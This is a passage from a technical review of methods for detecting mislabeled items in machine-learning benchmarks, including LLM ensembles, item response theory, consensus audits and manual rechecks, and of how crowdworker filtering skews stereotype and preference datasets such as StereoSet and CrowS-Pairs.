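| | Cartography | 14.5% | −0.020 | +0.014 |
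| Textual entailment (2,337 items) | Confident learning | 35.5% | +0.013 | +0.135 |
| | Cartography | 11.0% | 0.000 | +0.059 |

Filtering improved on the unfiltered data only once, with confident learning on the smallest set. Shevchenko and Bruches conclude that filtering helps on small, noisy data and makes little difference on large, clean data, where a classifier can tolerate a few errors. The evidence for this is weak because they ran each setting once and the entailment test set has only about 290 pairs. The gain of 0.013 is roughly four pairs and could easily be chance. The larger gap between the filtering methods and random removal is better evidence that the methods pick out unusual items, except on the emotion data, where confident learning did no better than random removal.

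Unusual items aren't necessarily mislabeled, and nobody checked the flagged ones by hand. In the entailment data, each classifier in the confident learning step trained on only about 1,750 pairs, so many of the 829 flags may reflect a weak classifier. In the acceptability data, 82% of the items flagged by confident learning had the label "unacceptable," which is the rarer label and probably the harder one to learn.

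Deleting a good item by mistake does little harm in training data. In a test set, automatic deletion makes the test easier because it removes items that models tend to get wrong, including some with correct labels. Flagged test items are more useful as a list for human reviewers to check.

### Ensembles of language models

A large language model can label an item from instructions alone, so it doesn't have to learn the task from the labels it is checking. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon et al., 2024) uses this approach to check four datasets whose labels record whether a generated text is factually consistent with its source text.

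Nahum and colleagues had GPT-4 and PaLM2, an earlier Google model, each judge every item under four differently worded prompts. They averaged the eight probabilities for each item, took the more probable label as the answer, and used that label's probability as the ensemble's confidence. Two of the researchers then judged, as experts, the items on which the ensemble disagreed with the published label. They worked separately without seeing either label, then discussed any differences.

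One disputed item is based on a news story about a 15-year-old who drove a tractor as a taxi for drunk friends. The generated summary describes him as "driving a taxi on a night taxi." The published label is "consistent," but the ensemble gave that label a 19% probability of being correct, and the experts also judged the summary inconsistent.

| Dataset | Generated text | Ensemble disagreed with the label | Experts found the label wrong | Lower bound for the whole dataset |
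|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Chatbot replies | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Claims about Wikipedia text | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Sentences with words swapped or reworded | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

Each sample had 160 items, and each lower bound is the bottom of a 95% confidence interval. Many errors remained in MNBM and BEGIN even though the annotators had been trained in two pilot studies and each label was decided by a majority vote of three annotators.

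Across the four datasets, the experts sided with the ensemble in a little under half of its disagreements with the published labels, from 28% on PAWS to 62% on BEGIN, so it was far from reliable on its own. When its confidence in a different label was above 95%, however, the published label was wrong over two thirds of the time. Reviewing only those items wastes less time but misses the errors where the ensemble's confidence was lower.

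Nahum and colleagues also paid Mechanical Turk workers to label 400 of the items, with three workers per item. To qualify, workers needed only 50 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate. They had to explain each answer, and the researchers rejected 49% of the submissions, mostly for copied text, meaningless explanations or explanations that contradicted the label. Agreement among the remaining workers was still barely above chance. In the table below, the disputed items are those on which the ensemble and the published label disagreed.

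| Annotators | Fleiss's kappa, all items | Fleiss's kappa, disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Experts, before discussion | | 0.49 |
| Experts, after discussion | | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 under four prompts | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| PaLM2 under four prompts | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Four different models | 0.52 | 0.39 |

Nahum and colleagues compare the agreement figures for GPT-4 and PaLM2 with those for experts. But asking one model the same question in four ways measures how stable its answers are, much like asking one person four times. The four different models are more like separate annotators, and on the disputed items they agreed with each other less than the two experts did before discussion.

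The workers' main problem was missing inconsistencies. Their majority vote labeled 76% of the items consistent. When all three workers chose "consistent," both the published label and the corrected one were "inconsistent" 38% of the time. Experts also missed inconsistencies, but less often. When they discussed their disagreements, 69% of the label changes were from consistent to inconsistent, because one expert had noticed a problem that the other had overlooked.

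Stricter screening of workers raised agreement among them, but their answers still did not match the experts'. For SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries with quality ratings, researchers hired workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.50 among these workers and 0.58 among the experts, but the workers' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'.

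The models' clearest advantage is cost. The 1,200 accepted crowd labels cost $572, including two pilots, or about 48 cents each. Running one GPT-4 prompt over all 640 items cost about $4.50, or 0.7 cents per label. The crowd cost excludes the time the researchers spent reading and rejecting submissions.

The ensemble's flags were also useful for training data. Nahum and colleagues trained a small model after removing the items where the ensemble's confident predictions differed from the labels, and again after switching those labels instead. At high confidence, switching worked better than removing, with a gain of up to 4%. When they chose the same number of items at random, switching did more harm than removing, as expected if most of the switched labels had been correct.

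### Item response theory

The results a benchmark accumulates from many models offer another way to find wrong labels. Stronger models should match a correct gold label more often than weaker ones, so a label that weaker models match more often is suspect.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a score, using statistics that psychologists developed for exams. In their formula, the probability that a model matches an item's gold label is

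P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, on a scale where the average model is 0, and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ rises in an S shape from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when ability and difficulty are the same, and a sets how steeply it rises. The floor, c, is the probability that a very weak model, which may be guessing, matches the label, and the ceiling, d, is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model does. For a four-choice item with a = 2, b = 0, c = 0.25 and d = 1, a model of ability −1 matches the label 34% of the time, an average model 63% and a model of ability 1 about 91%.

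Ranking items by their fitted ceiling, d, is a poor way to find wrong labels, even though a wrong label should lower the ceiling. Of the 19,164 items that Land and Bikel fitted, 12,357 had a ceiling above 0.999, so d couldn't rank them. The fitting procedure also sometimes settled on a poor solution. For example, one mislabeled item got a ceiling of 0.73 even though stronger models were clearly less likely to match its label.

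Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. As ability increases, the curve can only rise or stay flat with a ceiling of 1, and can only fall or stay flat with a ceiling of 0. They measure each fit by its average log-likelihood, which is 0 for a perfect fit and negative otherwise, and subtract the value for a ceiling of 1 from the value for a ceiling of 0. A positive result means the falling curve fits better.

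The calculation is easy to follow with five models, listed from weakest to strongest:

| Item | Matches the label? | Fit with ceiling 1 | Fit with ceiling 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no, no, yes, yes, yes | 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Hard | no, no, no, no, yes | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Suspicious | yes, yes, no, no, no | −0.67 | 0 | +0.67 |

For the suspicious item, a curve with a ceiling of 1 fits best when it stays flat at 40%, the share of models that matched the label. Its average log-likelihood is then 0.4 × ln 0.4 + 0.6 × ln 0.6 = −0.67. A curve with a ceiling of 0 fits almost perfectly because it can drop from nearly 100% to nearly 0% between the second model and the third. The hard item gets a negative score, although four of the five models missed it, because the strongest model got it right. Real scores are smaller because the results of many models never follow such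 a clean pattern.

Land and Bikel applied the method to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using 114 models from 2023 to 2026. Four of the benchmarks require choosing the better response to a prompt, and three consist of multiple-choice questions in mathematics and science. Most of the labels came from existing answer keys, automatic tests, construction rules or other models, while experts supplied those for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Few labels came from crowdworkers, but the method would work the same way on crowd labels because it uses only the models' answers.

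The score was positive for 874 items. Of the top 200, 95% had wrong labels, leaving aside items on which either answer was defensible. A much simpler ranking, by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the label, reached 91.5%, so the score's advantage was about seven items in 200. Ranking by disagreement among all 114 models reached only 73.5%, which suggests that most of the information comes from the strongest models. Precision in the top 100 fell with fewer models, from 98% with all 114 to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

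These figures have an important weakness, because a model supplied the reference labels. For each item, GPT-5.4 read up to three models' arguments for the published label and up to three for the main alternative, then judged whether the label was wrong. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Leaving it out of the group hardly changed the ranking, but it may make the same mistakes as the other strong models, whose arguments it was judging. When Land and Bikel reviewed the top items by hand, they found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended the label when both answers were acceptable.

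A deceptive question can also look mislabeled. The method gave positive scores to six of the 165 GPQA questions, whose labels Land and Bikel assumed to be correct. Weaker models seemed to guess on these six, while stronger ones converged on the same plausible wrong answer. GPQA's writers chose the wrong options to be tempting, and the models' answers alone can't distinguish a deceptive question from a mislabeled one.

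By reading flagged items, Land and Bikel traced wrong labels to three causes:

- **Mechanical rules.** Some benchmarks mark a response as better because it satisfies a rule used to build the data. RM-Bench, for example, includes pairs in which a correct but very short response competes with a detailed one that contains a deliberately inserted mistake. The short response can be so thin that the detailed one is still better. The method flagged 32% of the items in RM-Bench's hard chat section.
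- **Errors copied from source datasets.** Mistakes in the answers of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, reappeared in newer benchmarks built from them, sometimes in many variants. In the section of one benchmark that takes its answers from MMLU-Pro, the method flagged 14% of the items.
- **No single best answer.** Some items had duplicate options, depended on a convention that the question didn't state, or compared two nearly equivalent responses.

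The second cause matters for crowdsourced data because a wrong crowd label can also remain in copies after the original benchmark is corrected. People who use those copies may not know where the label came from.

Wrong labels can also reveal models that have learned a benchmark's published answers. One reward model, a model that scores responses, chose the published answer on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have been trained on those items or on data derived from them, but Land and Bikel couldn't check because its developer hasn't released the training data.

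### Audits by consensus

If every strong model gives the same answer and the key has a different one, the key is probably wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this on MMLU in a preprint dated December 1, 2026, which EconoTimes covered in *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). MMLU isn't crowdsourced. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports that university students collected its questions from free online sources and that some errors arose in copying, for example where the source gives the answer as B and MMLU gives C.

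Yue and Vance gave 5,406 of the questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve gave the same answer, which differed from the key. One of these was about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The answer in the key was that both fall, while the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the standard textbook answer.

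An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had settled 34 of the 69 questions. Yue and Vance resolved 29 of the other 35 and left six open. The answer key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different option on the other.

Agreement among all twelve models on an answer other than the key's was therefore a very reliable sign of a wrong key, but it missed most of the wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had corrected the keys of 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the models all agreed on an answer other than the original key's for only 34 of these, or 40%.

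If unanimous opposition catches 40% of wrong keys, then the 63 it caught imply roughly 158 in all, or 2.9% of the questions. This estimate could well be too low, because errors that are obvious to experts are probably also obvious to models, which would make the 40% too high.

Consensus is less informative on harder questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions and then had Claude Opus 5.5 review 612 of the answer keys. Opus received only the question, the options and the key, and had to choose its own answer before judging the key. It flagged 68 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed, and none of 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve answered correctly.

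On 94 of the questions that no model got right, at least eight models gave the same answer, which didn't match the key. After a second look at the flags, the review upheld a problem with the key on 59 of these questions (63%), and on 45 of those 59 the review's answer matched the models' answer. On the other 35 questions, the models may have made the same mistake. Clinicians have not yet reviewed the flagged questions, so these figures rest only on a model's judgment.

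Recent models can also find faults in more complicated tasks. *VADE* (2026) tested this with tasks for AI agents based on professional documents. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra each reviewed 50 finance tasks that experts had also reviewed. Both found all five problems that the experts had found, along with others that the experts didn't confirm. Five is a small sample, so a reviewer who catches only 55% of problems would still find all five about one time in 20. *VADE* recommends using models as a first screen and having an expert check what they flag.

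### Rereading everything

A full manual review can show how many errors models would miss. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, reread the 275 entries in FOLIO's validation set and 100 test entries from MALLS. Both datasets pair English sentences with translations into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements such as "every student owns a book." GPT-4 generated MALLS, and FOLIO was partly made by hand, so neither is ordinary crowd labeling.

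Two reviewers with training in logic each checked half of the entries and then checked each other's half. They disagreed about whether a formula was correct on 9.1% of the FOLIO entries and 7% of the MALLS entries, and settled every disagreement by discussion. They found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries. Most of the errors were valid formulas that misrepresented the sentence. The reviewers also judged 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries ambiguous, meaning that the English allowed more than one defensible formula.

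The FOLIO figure depends partly on how the entries are counted. The 275 entries consist of 202 single sentences and 73 stories of about six sentences each, and a story counts as wrong if any of its sentences is wrong. If errors occurred independently in each sentence, an error rate of about 27% per sentence would make 42.5% of the entries wrong.

FOLIO also has ordinary labels, which record whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given the story. Brunello and colleagues used Z3, a program that solves logic problems, to work out the label implied by each set of formulas. It differed from the published label 18% of the time. This check doesn't depend on a language model's output, but it can't show whether the formulas or the label is wrong when they conflict. Most of the conflicts came from bad formulas. The reviewers corrected the labels of 17 of the 202 conclusions (8.4%).

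After the corrections, the measured accuracy of three models rose by 11 to 23 percentage points on FOLIO and by 16 to 20 on MALLS. Gemma 4, the strongest of the three, went from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO. Fixing the wrong formulas may not explain the whole rise, because the models also received a corrected list of the symbols they could use, which may have made the task easier.

Brunello and colleagues then used their corrected data to test how much reading a model could save human reviewers. The model judges each formula as correct, incorrect or uncertain and writes a replacement for any it doesn't judge correct. A person reviews the formulas judged uncertain first, then those judged incorrect, then those judged correct.

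| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Share to review in random order, without a model, to reach 90% accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| Share to review in the model's order, starting from its replacements | 20% | 5% |

Much of the saving comes from the model correcting many entries before anyone reads them. The calculation assumes a reviewer who corrects every wrong formula they see, but the two real reviewers disagreed on up to a tenth of the entries. The method can also introduce errors. It worsened up to 5% of the 213 student formulas that an automatic tool had already verified.

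### Errors that models share with the key

Every method that starts from disagreement between models and labels misses the wrong labels that the models agree with. Nahum and colleagues' experts read only the disputed items, so their error rates of 6.2% to 21.2% leave out any error that the ensemble shared. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items from their analysis because every generative model gave the same answer. They inspected the 27 where that answer contradicted the label, but they would not have noticed a wrong label among the others.

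Agreement among models is weak evidence of correctness on difficult material. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight answers from language models all agreed. The unanimous answer differed from the published key 13% to 22% of the time on three sets of questions, and 79% of the time on a fourth set written to be much harder. Some of these keys may be wrong, but probably not most of them.

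Asking the models to argue against their own answer changed none of 746 unanimous votes. Showing them documents with evidence for another answer reversed 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones. An audit could use the second method to look for wrong labels among items on which the models and the answer key agree, though it would still miss most of the shared mistakes.

Models may also match a wrong key because they saw it in training. Nahum and colleagues point out that a model that had memorized a dataset would tend to repeat its errors, so their method would find fewer of them. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) describes a way to expose such keys by injecting noise. In one MMLU question, the task is to pick which of four events is a biotic (living) factor that could affect a population's growth. The keyed answer is the destruction of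 the ozone layer. With noise added, the model chose a sudden drop in animal food instead.

Checking only the disputed items also biases later scores. Suppose a task has two possible answers and an ensemble labels every item. The ensemble gets a point for each item where it agrees with the gold label, and an expert checks only the items where it disagrees. If the expert upholds the label, the ensemble's score stays the same. If the expert changes the label, the ensemble gains a point because its answer is the only other one, so the audit can raise its score but never lower it.

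How much this matters depends on how often the ensemble and the annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and that models A and B are each wrong on 100 items. A makes the same mistake as the annotators on 50 items. B's mistakes are unrelated to those of A or the annotators, so it makes the same mistake as the annotators on only ten. An audit that checks the items on which A disagrees with the labels gives these results:

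| | True accuracy | Score before the audit | Score after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Model B | 90% | 82% | 86% |

The audit corrects 50 labels, which improves the data. But the 50 wrong labels that remain are all on items that A also gets wrong, so A scores above its true accuracy. Although the two models are equally good, the gap between their scores has grown from eight points to nine.

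The results in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* are consistent with some bias of this kind. GPT-4 and PaLM2, which made up the ensemble, each gained ten points of accuracy after the corrections. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gained nine, two versions of Mistral gained six and Llama 3 gained three. Neither of the two small classifiers trained on the original labels gained, and one lost three points. Nahum and colleagues suggest that these classifiers had learned the errors in their training data, which is plausible. Stronger models would also gain more from an unbiased correction, so the pattern alone doesn't show how much of the gain is real.

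If experts recheck only the labels that a model ensemble disagrees with, their corrections can't lower the ensemble's score. When a question has more than two options, a correction may leave the score unchanged because the expert can choose a third answer. *EVADE* has language models write and then score explanations for each label, rather than checking only disagreements. It can still miss an error when the models give a bad explanation a high score.

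To find the errors that models miss, people can also read a random sample of the items on which the models and the key agree. The sample has to be fairly large, because if reviewers find no errors in 60 such items, the error rate among all the agreed items could still be about 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 items with no errors. The 60 control questions in *From Small to Large* were a sample of this kind, but a model reviewed them, so it would have missed any mistake it shared with the twelve models and the key.

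## How filtered data can end up skewed toward some attributes

A filter that applies the same rule to every item can still remove some kinds of item far more often than others. The filtered benchmark then has a different mix of topics, labels or wordings from the original data, and the remaining errors may be concentrated in one part of it.

### How one rule leads to unequal survival

Suppose a benchmark builder collects 1,000 items about gender and 1,000 about religion, and keeps those that at least three of five workers approve. Each worker approves a gender item 90% of the time and a religion item 60% of the time, perhaps because many workers know little about the religions. By the binomial formula used earlier for majority votes, 99% of gender items and 68% of religion items pass the filter, so the filtered benchmark is 59% gender items and 41% religion items.

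Stricter rules skew the same items further:

| Approvals needed | Gender items that survive | Religion items that survive | Resulting mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 68% | 59 to 41 |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 34% | 73 to 27 |
| 3 of 3 | 73% | 22% | 77 to 23 |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 8% | 88 to 12 |

If the religion items were worse, removing them improved the data, but the benchmark's average score now mostly reflects the gender items. If the workers didn't know enough to judge the religion items, the filter removed good ones. The approval rates look the same in both cases, so the builder has to read some of the rejected items to tell which happened.

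Workers are more likely to accept a wrong item if it matches a common misconception or if few of them know the subject, so the errors that survive filtering are also concentrated in such items. A wrong item that 30% of workers accept passes a three-of-five vote 16% of the time, and one that 60% accept passes 68% of the time.

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of sports and medical items, and a fifth of each are wrong. Each worker approves 90% of the correct items on both topics, but accepts 30% of the wrong sports items and 60% of the wrong medical ones. If five workers vote independently on each item and the majority decides, about 4% of the remaining sports items are wrong, compared with 15% of the medical ones. Rechecking a random sample of the whole filtered benchmark would give an estimated error rate of about 10%, which is too high for sports and too low for medicine.

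### Filtering in two stereotype benchmarks

Two crowdsourced benchmarks from 2020, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, test whether a language model assigns higher probability to stereotypes than to their opposites. A score of 50% means the model favors neither, and a higher score means it favors the stereotypes.

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) started from 321 terms for social groups in four domains: gender, profession, race and religion. Given a term, Mechanical Turk workers in the United States wrote a sentence with a blank and three ways to fill it. In "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys," for example, "soft" is the stereotype, "determined" is the anti-stereotype and "fish" is an unrelated word. In other items, the three options are whole sentences that might come next.

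For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) asked workers to write pairs of nearly identical sentences, one about a disadvantaged group and one about an advantaged group. "Fat people can never really be attractive" is paired with the same sentence about thin people. The benchmark covers nine types of bias, including age, disability and nationality.

| | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
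| What changes within an item | The description | The group |
| Votes needed | 3 of 5 checkers | 3 of 6, counting the writer |
| Share of items kept | 83% | 75% |
| Valid on a later recheck | 62 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Because the writer's vote counts in CrowS-Pairs, a pair needs approval from only two of the five checkers. If each checker had a 30% chance of accepting a wrong pair, it would pass such a vote 47% of the time, compared with 16% under StereoSet's rule. But checkers had to agree both that a pair was valid and that its sentences differed only in the group mentioned. Nangia and colleagues calculate that a pair would meet all the criteria 23% of the time if everyone answered at random.

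Nangia and colleagues rechecked 100 randomly chosen published items from each benchmark, with five new workers judging each item. The benchmark with the looser vote scored 18 points higher. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance with samples of this size, though Nangia and colleagues had built one of the two benchmarks. The result suggests that how workers wrote the items mattered more than how many approvals an item needed.

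The vote was close on many items in both benchmarks. With five workers and two possible answers, the majority is always at least 60%. On average, 75% of the new workers sided with the majority on a StereoSet item and 78% on a CrowS-Pairs item. If 70% of all workers favored the same answer on every item, the average would be about 75%. An item that 70% of workers approve passes a three-of-five vote 84% of the time, so repeating the vote would drop some items that passed before.

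Nangia and colleagues blame some of StereoSet's bad items on its prompts. Many of the prompt terms were names of countries or nationalities, such as "Norwegian," and a worker who knows no stereotype about Norwegians still has to write one. Checkers who don't know one either have trouble judging the result. These errors would be concentrated in the race domain, which includes these terms.

The votes don't seem to have changed the balance between broad categories much. In CrowS-Pairs, checkers removed about 25% of the pairs that express a stereotype and about the same share of those that violate one. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports that individual StereoSet annotators agreed with the final label at similar rates across domains, from 86.4% for gender to 87.6% for profession. If the domains had differed as much as gender and religion in the invented example, agreement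 on the surviving items would still be about 90% in one and 72% in the other.

Most of the imbalance between topics existed before annotators voted on which items to keep. Race makes up about 45% of StereoSet and religion about 7%, largely because Nadeem and colleagues used 149 terms for race and 12 for religion. Every domain has about 50 items per term except religion, which has about 100. In CrowS-Pairs, workers chose their own topics, and race makes up 34% of the pairs while disability makes up 4%. Workers earned a $1 bonus for every four pairs that covered four different types of bias. The mix would probably have been narrower without it, since pilot studies had shown that the bonus was essential for covering all nine types.

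### Faults that passed the vote

In 2021, Blodgett and colleagues listed 22 common pitfalls in stereotype benchmarks, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Some concern the idea behind an item, such as a "stereotype" that is harmless or that nobody holds. Others concern how the item is written, such as a pair whose two sentences differ in more than the group they mention.

Later teams that translated the benchmarks counted and corrected some of these faults. Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2024), in *BanStereoSet*, translated StereoSet items into Bangla. In the 681 they ended up with, they corrected five kinds of fault:

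| Fault | Items | Example of a correction |
|---|---|---|
| The group and the description don't belong together | 58 | A sentence about "black" African food became one about a man |
| The stereotype is harmless or irrelevant | 47 | "Proud" became "stubborn" in a sentence about Eritreans |
| The sentence is unnatural | 35 | People who "wear hair" now wear sun hats |
| The options aren't a stereotype and its opposite | 15 | "Kid" and "men" became "artists" and "leaders" |
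| A stereotype of a broad group is applied to a narrower one | 9 | |

If no item had two faults, these corrections affected 24% of the items. All of them had passed StereoSet's vote.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues kept a sentence only if at least three of their four annotators, all native Bangla speakers, agreed. They report starting from all of StereoSet's single-sentence items. The public set has 2,106 of these, so about a third were kept. Gender items make up about 12% of StereoSet's single-sentence items but 26% of those kept, while the share of race items fell from 45% to 35%. If the public set has the same mix as the whole benchmark, a gender item was nearly three times as likely to be kept as a race item. Annotators in Bangladesh may have found it easier to judge a sentence about women than one about Eritreans or Norwegians. Selection steps other than the consensus rule could also explain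 some of the difference.

For CrowS-Pairs, Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022), in *French CrowS-Pairs*, found faults in 150 of the 1,508 pairs while translating them:

- In 64 pairs, a second change altered the meaning. "Women always get into situations" was paired with a sentence saying that men don't always do so.
- In 64 pairs, the two sentences referred to different types of bias, as when "poor" was paired with "white" instead of "rich."
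- In 22 pairs, the sentences differed in an extra word that didn't change the meaning, such as "pretending" and "acting."

Nangia and colleagues had noticed only 23 pairs that failed to isolate the stereotype, even though checkers had voted on whether the group was the only thing that changed. A reader looking for a stereotype can easily miss a stray "don't" that a translator, who has to deal with every word, is more likely to notice.

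Volunteers in the French project also judged which type of bias each translated sentence expressed. In half of 2,599 judgments they chose the original category, and in 18% they said the sentence fit none. One example, "Marie was scared of the spider and shrieked," matches a stereotype about women, but on its own it only describes one person. Névéol and colleagues corrected the faults in both English and French, and the English models' overall bias scores changed little.

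### Items that a rule for agreement disfavors

Filters that require workers to agree on an item's category as well as its quality are more likely to remove items that fit two categories. CrowS-Pairs dropped a pair if the annotators who approved it had no majority for one type of bias. Suppose four people approve a pair about Chinese people, and each is equally likely to label the bias as race or nationality. They will split two to two 38% of the time, and the filter will drop the pair even though all four consider it valid.

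Nangia and colleagues tried letting workers choose several categories, but this made the categories much less reliable. They kept one pair about Chinese and American people that three annotators labeled race and two labeled nationality. They argue that such a split is a sign of bias against two identities at once, not just noise.

*From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) describes a multilingual stereotype benchmark with a stricter filtering rule. Three native-language workers on Mechanical Turk label each item with one of seven options: no stereotype, or a positive or negative stereotype about gender, race or religion. The benchmark keeps only items on which all three choose the same stereotype option. If each worker has a two-thirds chance of labeling a negative stereotype about Muslim women as religion and a one-third chance of labeling it as gender, all three will agree on a category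 only a third of the time, even though none of them doubts that the stereotype is negative.

A builder can even out the counts by collecting extra items until each category meets its quota. The researchers did this for positive and negative English gender stereotypes. But a quota can balance only the attributes that the builder thought to count. It wouldn't bring back the items about Muslim women, because each of them would count toward either gender or religion.

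Filtering by kappa can also remove the wrong category, because kappa is low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) reports agreement on stereotypes in Bangladesh among paid university students, not crowdworkers. For English items about mental health, 90% of the labels picked the group the stereotype was meant to target, but Fleiss's kappa was 0.021. A rule that dropped categories with low kappa would remove mental health, even though the annotators' answers there were among the most consistent.

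The researchers therefore relied mainly on another statistic, Gwet's AC1. It estimates chance agreement by summing π(1 − π) over the K labels and dividing by K − 1, where π is the share of all answers that a label received. If three labels have shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, and annotators agree 82% of the time, chance agreement is (0.09 + 0.0475 + 0.0475) / 2, or about 0.09, and AC1 is (0.82 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or about 0.80. Kappa for the same answers would be close to zero.

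The choice of annotators can decide which items pass. For *COBIAS*, Govil, Jain and colleagues (2024) took 3,614 items from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet and had a language model mark places where context could be added. Three annotators from management, linguistics and other academic fields judged whether those places were suitable. All three agreed on 23% of the items, slightly less than if each had answered at random, and their Fleiss's kappa was −0.08.

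Interviews showed that the annotators had different ideas of what context meant. Govil and colleagues then added two annotators from human-computer interaction, whose kappa with each other was 0.71, and accepted the 2,291 items with at least two-thirds agreement. They attribute the high kappa to the pair's shared background in computer science. The pair's agreement may therefore depend more on their training than on the items, and the accepted items may reflect one profession's idea of context.

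### How the mix of items changes results

Skewed data would matter less if every kind of item gave the same result. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested this by comparing the gender items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. An expert reviewed all 462 without knowing which benchmark each came from, using Blodgett and colleagues' pitfalls plus a category for pairs with the two sentences the wrong way round. The expert rewrote faulty items so that only gender differed between the two sentences, and removed those that needed too much rewriting, which left 410. One deleted StereoSet item contrasted a young grandfather with an old one, a difference of age rather than gender.

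The expert then sorted the items by the kind of stereotype:

| Kind of stereotype | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and behaviors, such as being bad at outdoor activities | 22% | 53% |
| Attitudes and beliefs, such as women being too emotional for science | 43% | 35% |
| Personality traits and physical characteristics together | 35% | 12% |

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar describe StereoSet as emphasizing psychological traits, although attitudes and beliefs are the largest category in their count. The mismatch may come from their sorting rule, which required the expert to choose roles over attitudes and attitudes over traits when a sentence fit more than one category. Sentences that mention a trait could therefore end up under attitudes. Either way, CrowS-Pairs leans much further toward behavior than StereoSet does.

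These figures cover only published items, so they can't show whether the writers or the checkers caused the difference. The writing tasks are a likely cause. StereoSet workers filled a blank with a word that describes a group, which encourages adjectives. CrowS-Pairs workers could start from the opening of a story, which encourages actions. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar point out that the checkers in both projects only confirmed that a stereotype was present. Nobody checked whether each dataset covered the different kinds of stereotype.

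Zakizadeh and Pilehvar then scored about 20 models on each benchmark and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Version of the data | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original items | 0.325 | 0.174 |
| After correcting faulty items | 0.447 | 0.048 |
| After also balancing the four kinds of stereotype | 0.667 | 0.001 |

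They balanced the data by weighting each item by one divided by the number of items of its kind, so each of the four kinds contributed a quarter of the score. Balancing raised the correlation by 0.22, while correcting faults raised it by 0.12. A second way of scoring sentences gave correlations of 0.289, 0.346 and 0.571. The weights also changed which benchmark made a model look more biased. One version of RoBERTa, an older language model, scored 60 on CrowS-Pairs and 69 on StereoSet before balancing, and 70 and 67 after.

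This is reasonable evidence that the mix matters, but the estimates are imprecise. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.447 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.74, and one of 0.667 with a true value from about 0.32 to 0.86. The models were also closely related, since all were versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which date from 2018 and 2019, and most had been treated to reduce bias. It is unclear from this study whether current models would show the same pattern.

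The mix of attributes also can't explain all the disagreement between the two benchmarks, because they rank models differently even on items of the same kind. The correlation between them was 0.787 on personality traits but only 0.303 on roles and behaviors. Balancing cut roles and behaviors from over half of the CrowS-Pairs score to a quarter, so part of the improvement may come from giving less weight to the items on which the benchmarks disagree most.

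Balancing a small set can also make its score depend heavily on a few items. Of the 187 corrected CrowS-Pairs items, 100 concern roles and 65 concern attitudes, which leaves 22 for the other two kinds. Physical characteristics is the smaller of these, so it has at most 11 items. These items make up a quarter of the balanced score, so one bad item would shift it by more than two points.

### Style and difficulty in preference labels

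Some benchmarks test whether a model can tell which of two answers people prefer. Their gold labels come from votes on each pair, and filters usually keep the pairs on which voters agree. In 2024, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported that crowdworkers perceived fewer factual errors in answers with an assertive tone. Filtering for agreement can turn this bias into a skew toward assertive answers.

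Suppose one answer in every pair is accurate, and in half the pairs the accurate answer is also the more assertive one. Workers choose the accurate answer 90% of the time in those pairs, but only 60% of the time when the inaccurate answer sounds more confident. A builder keeps the pairs on which at least four of five workers agree:

| Pairs in which the more assertive answer is | Share that survives | Wrong labels among survivors |
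|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 92% | Under 0.1% |
| Inaccurate | 42% | 21% |

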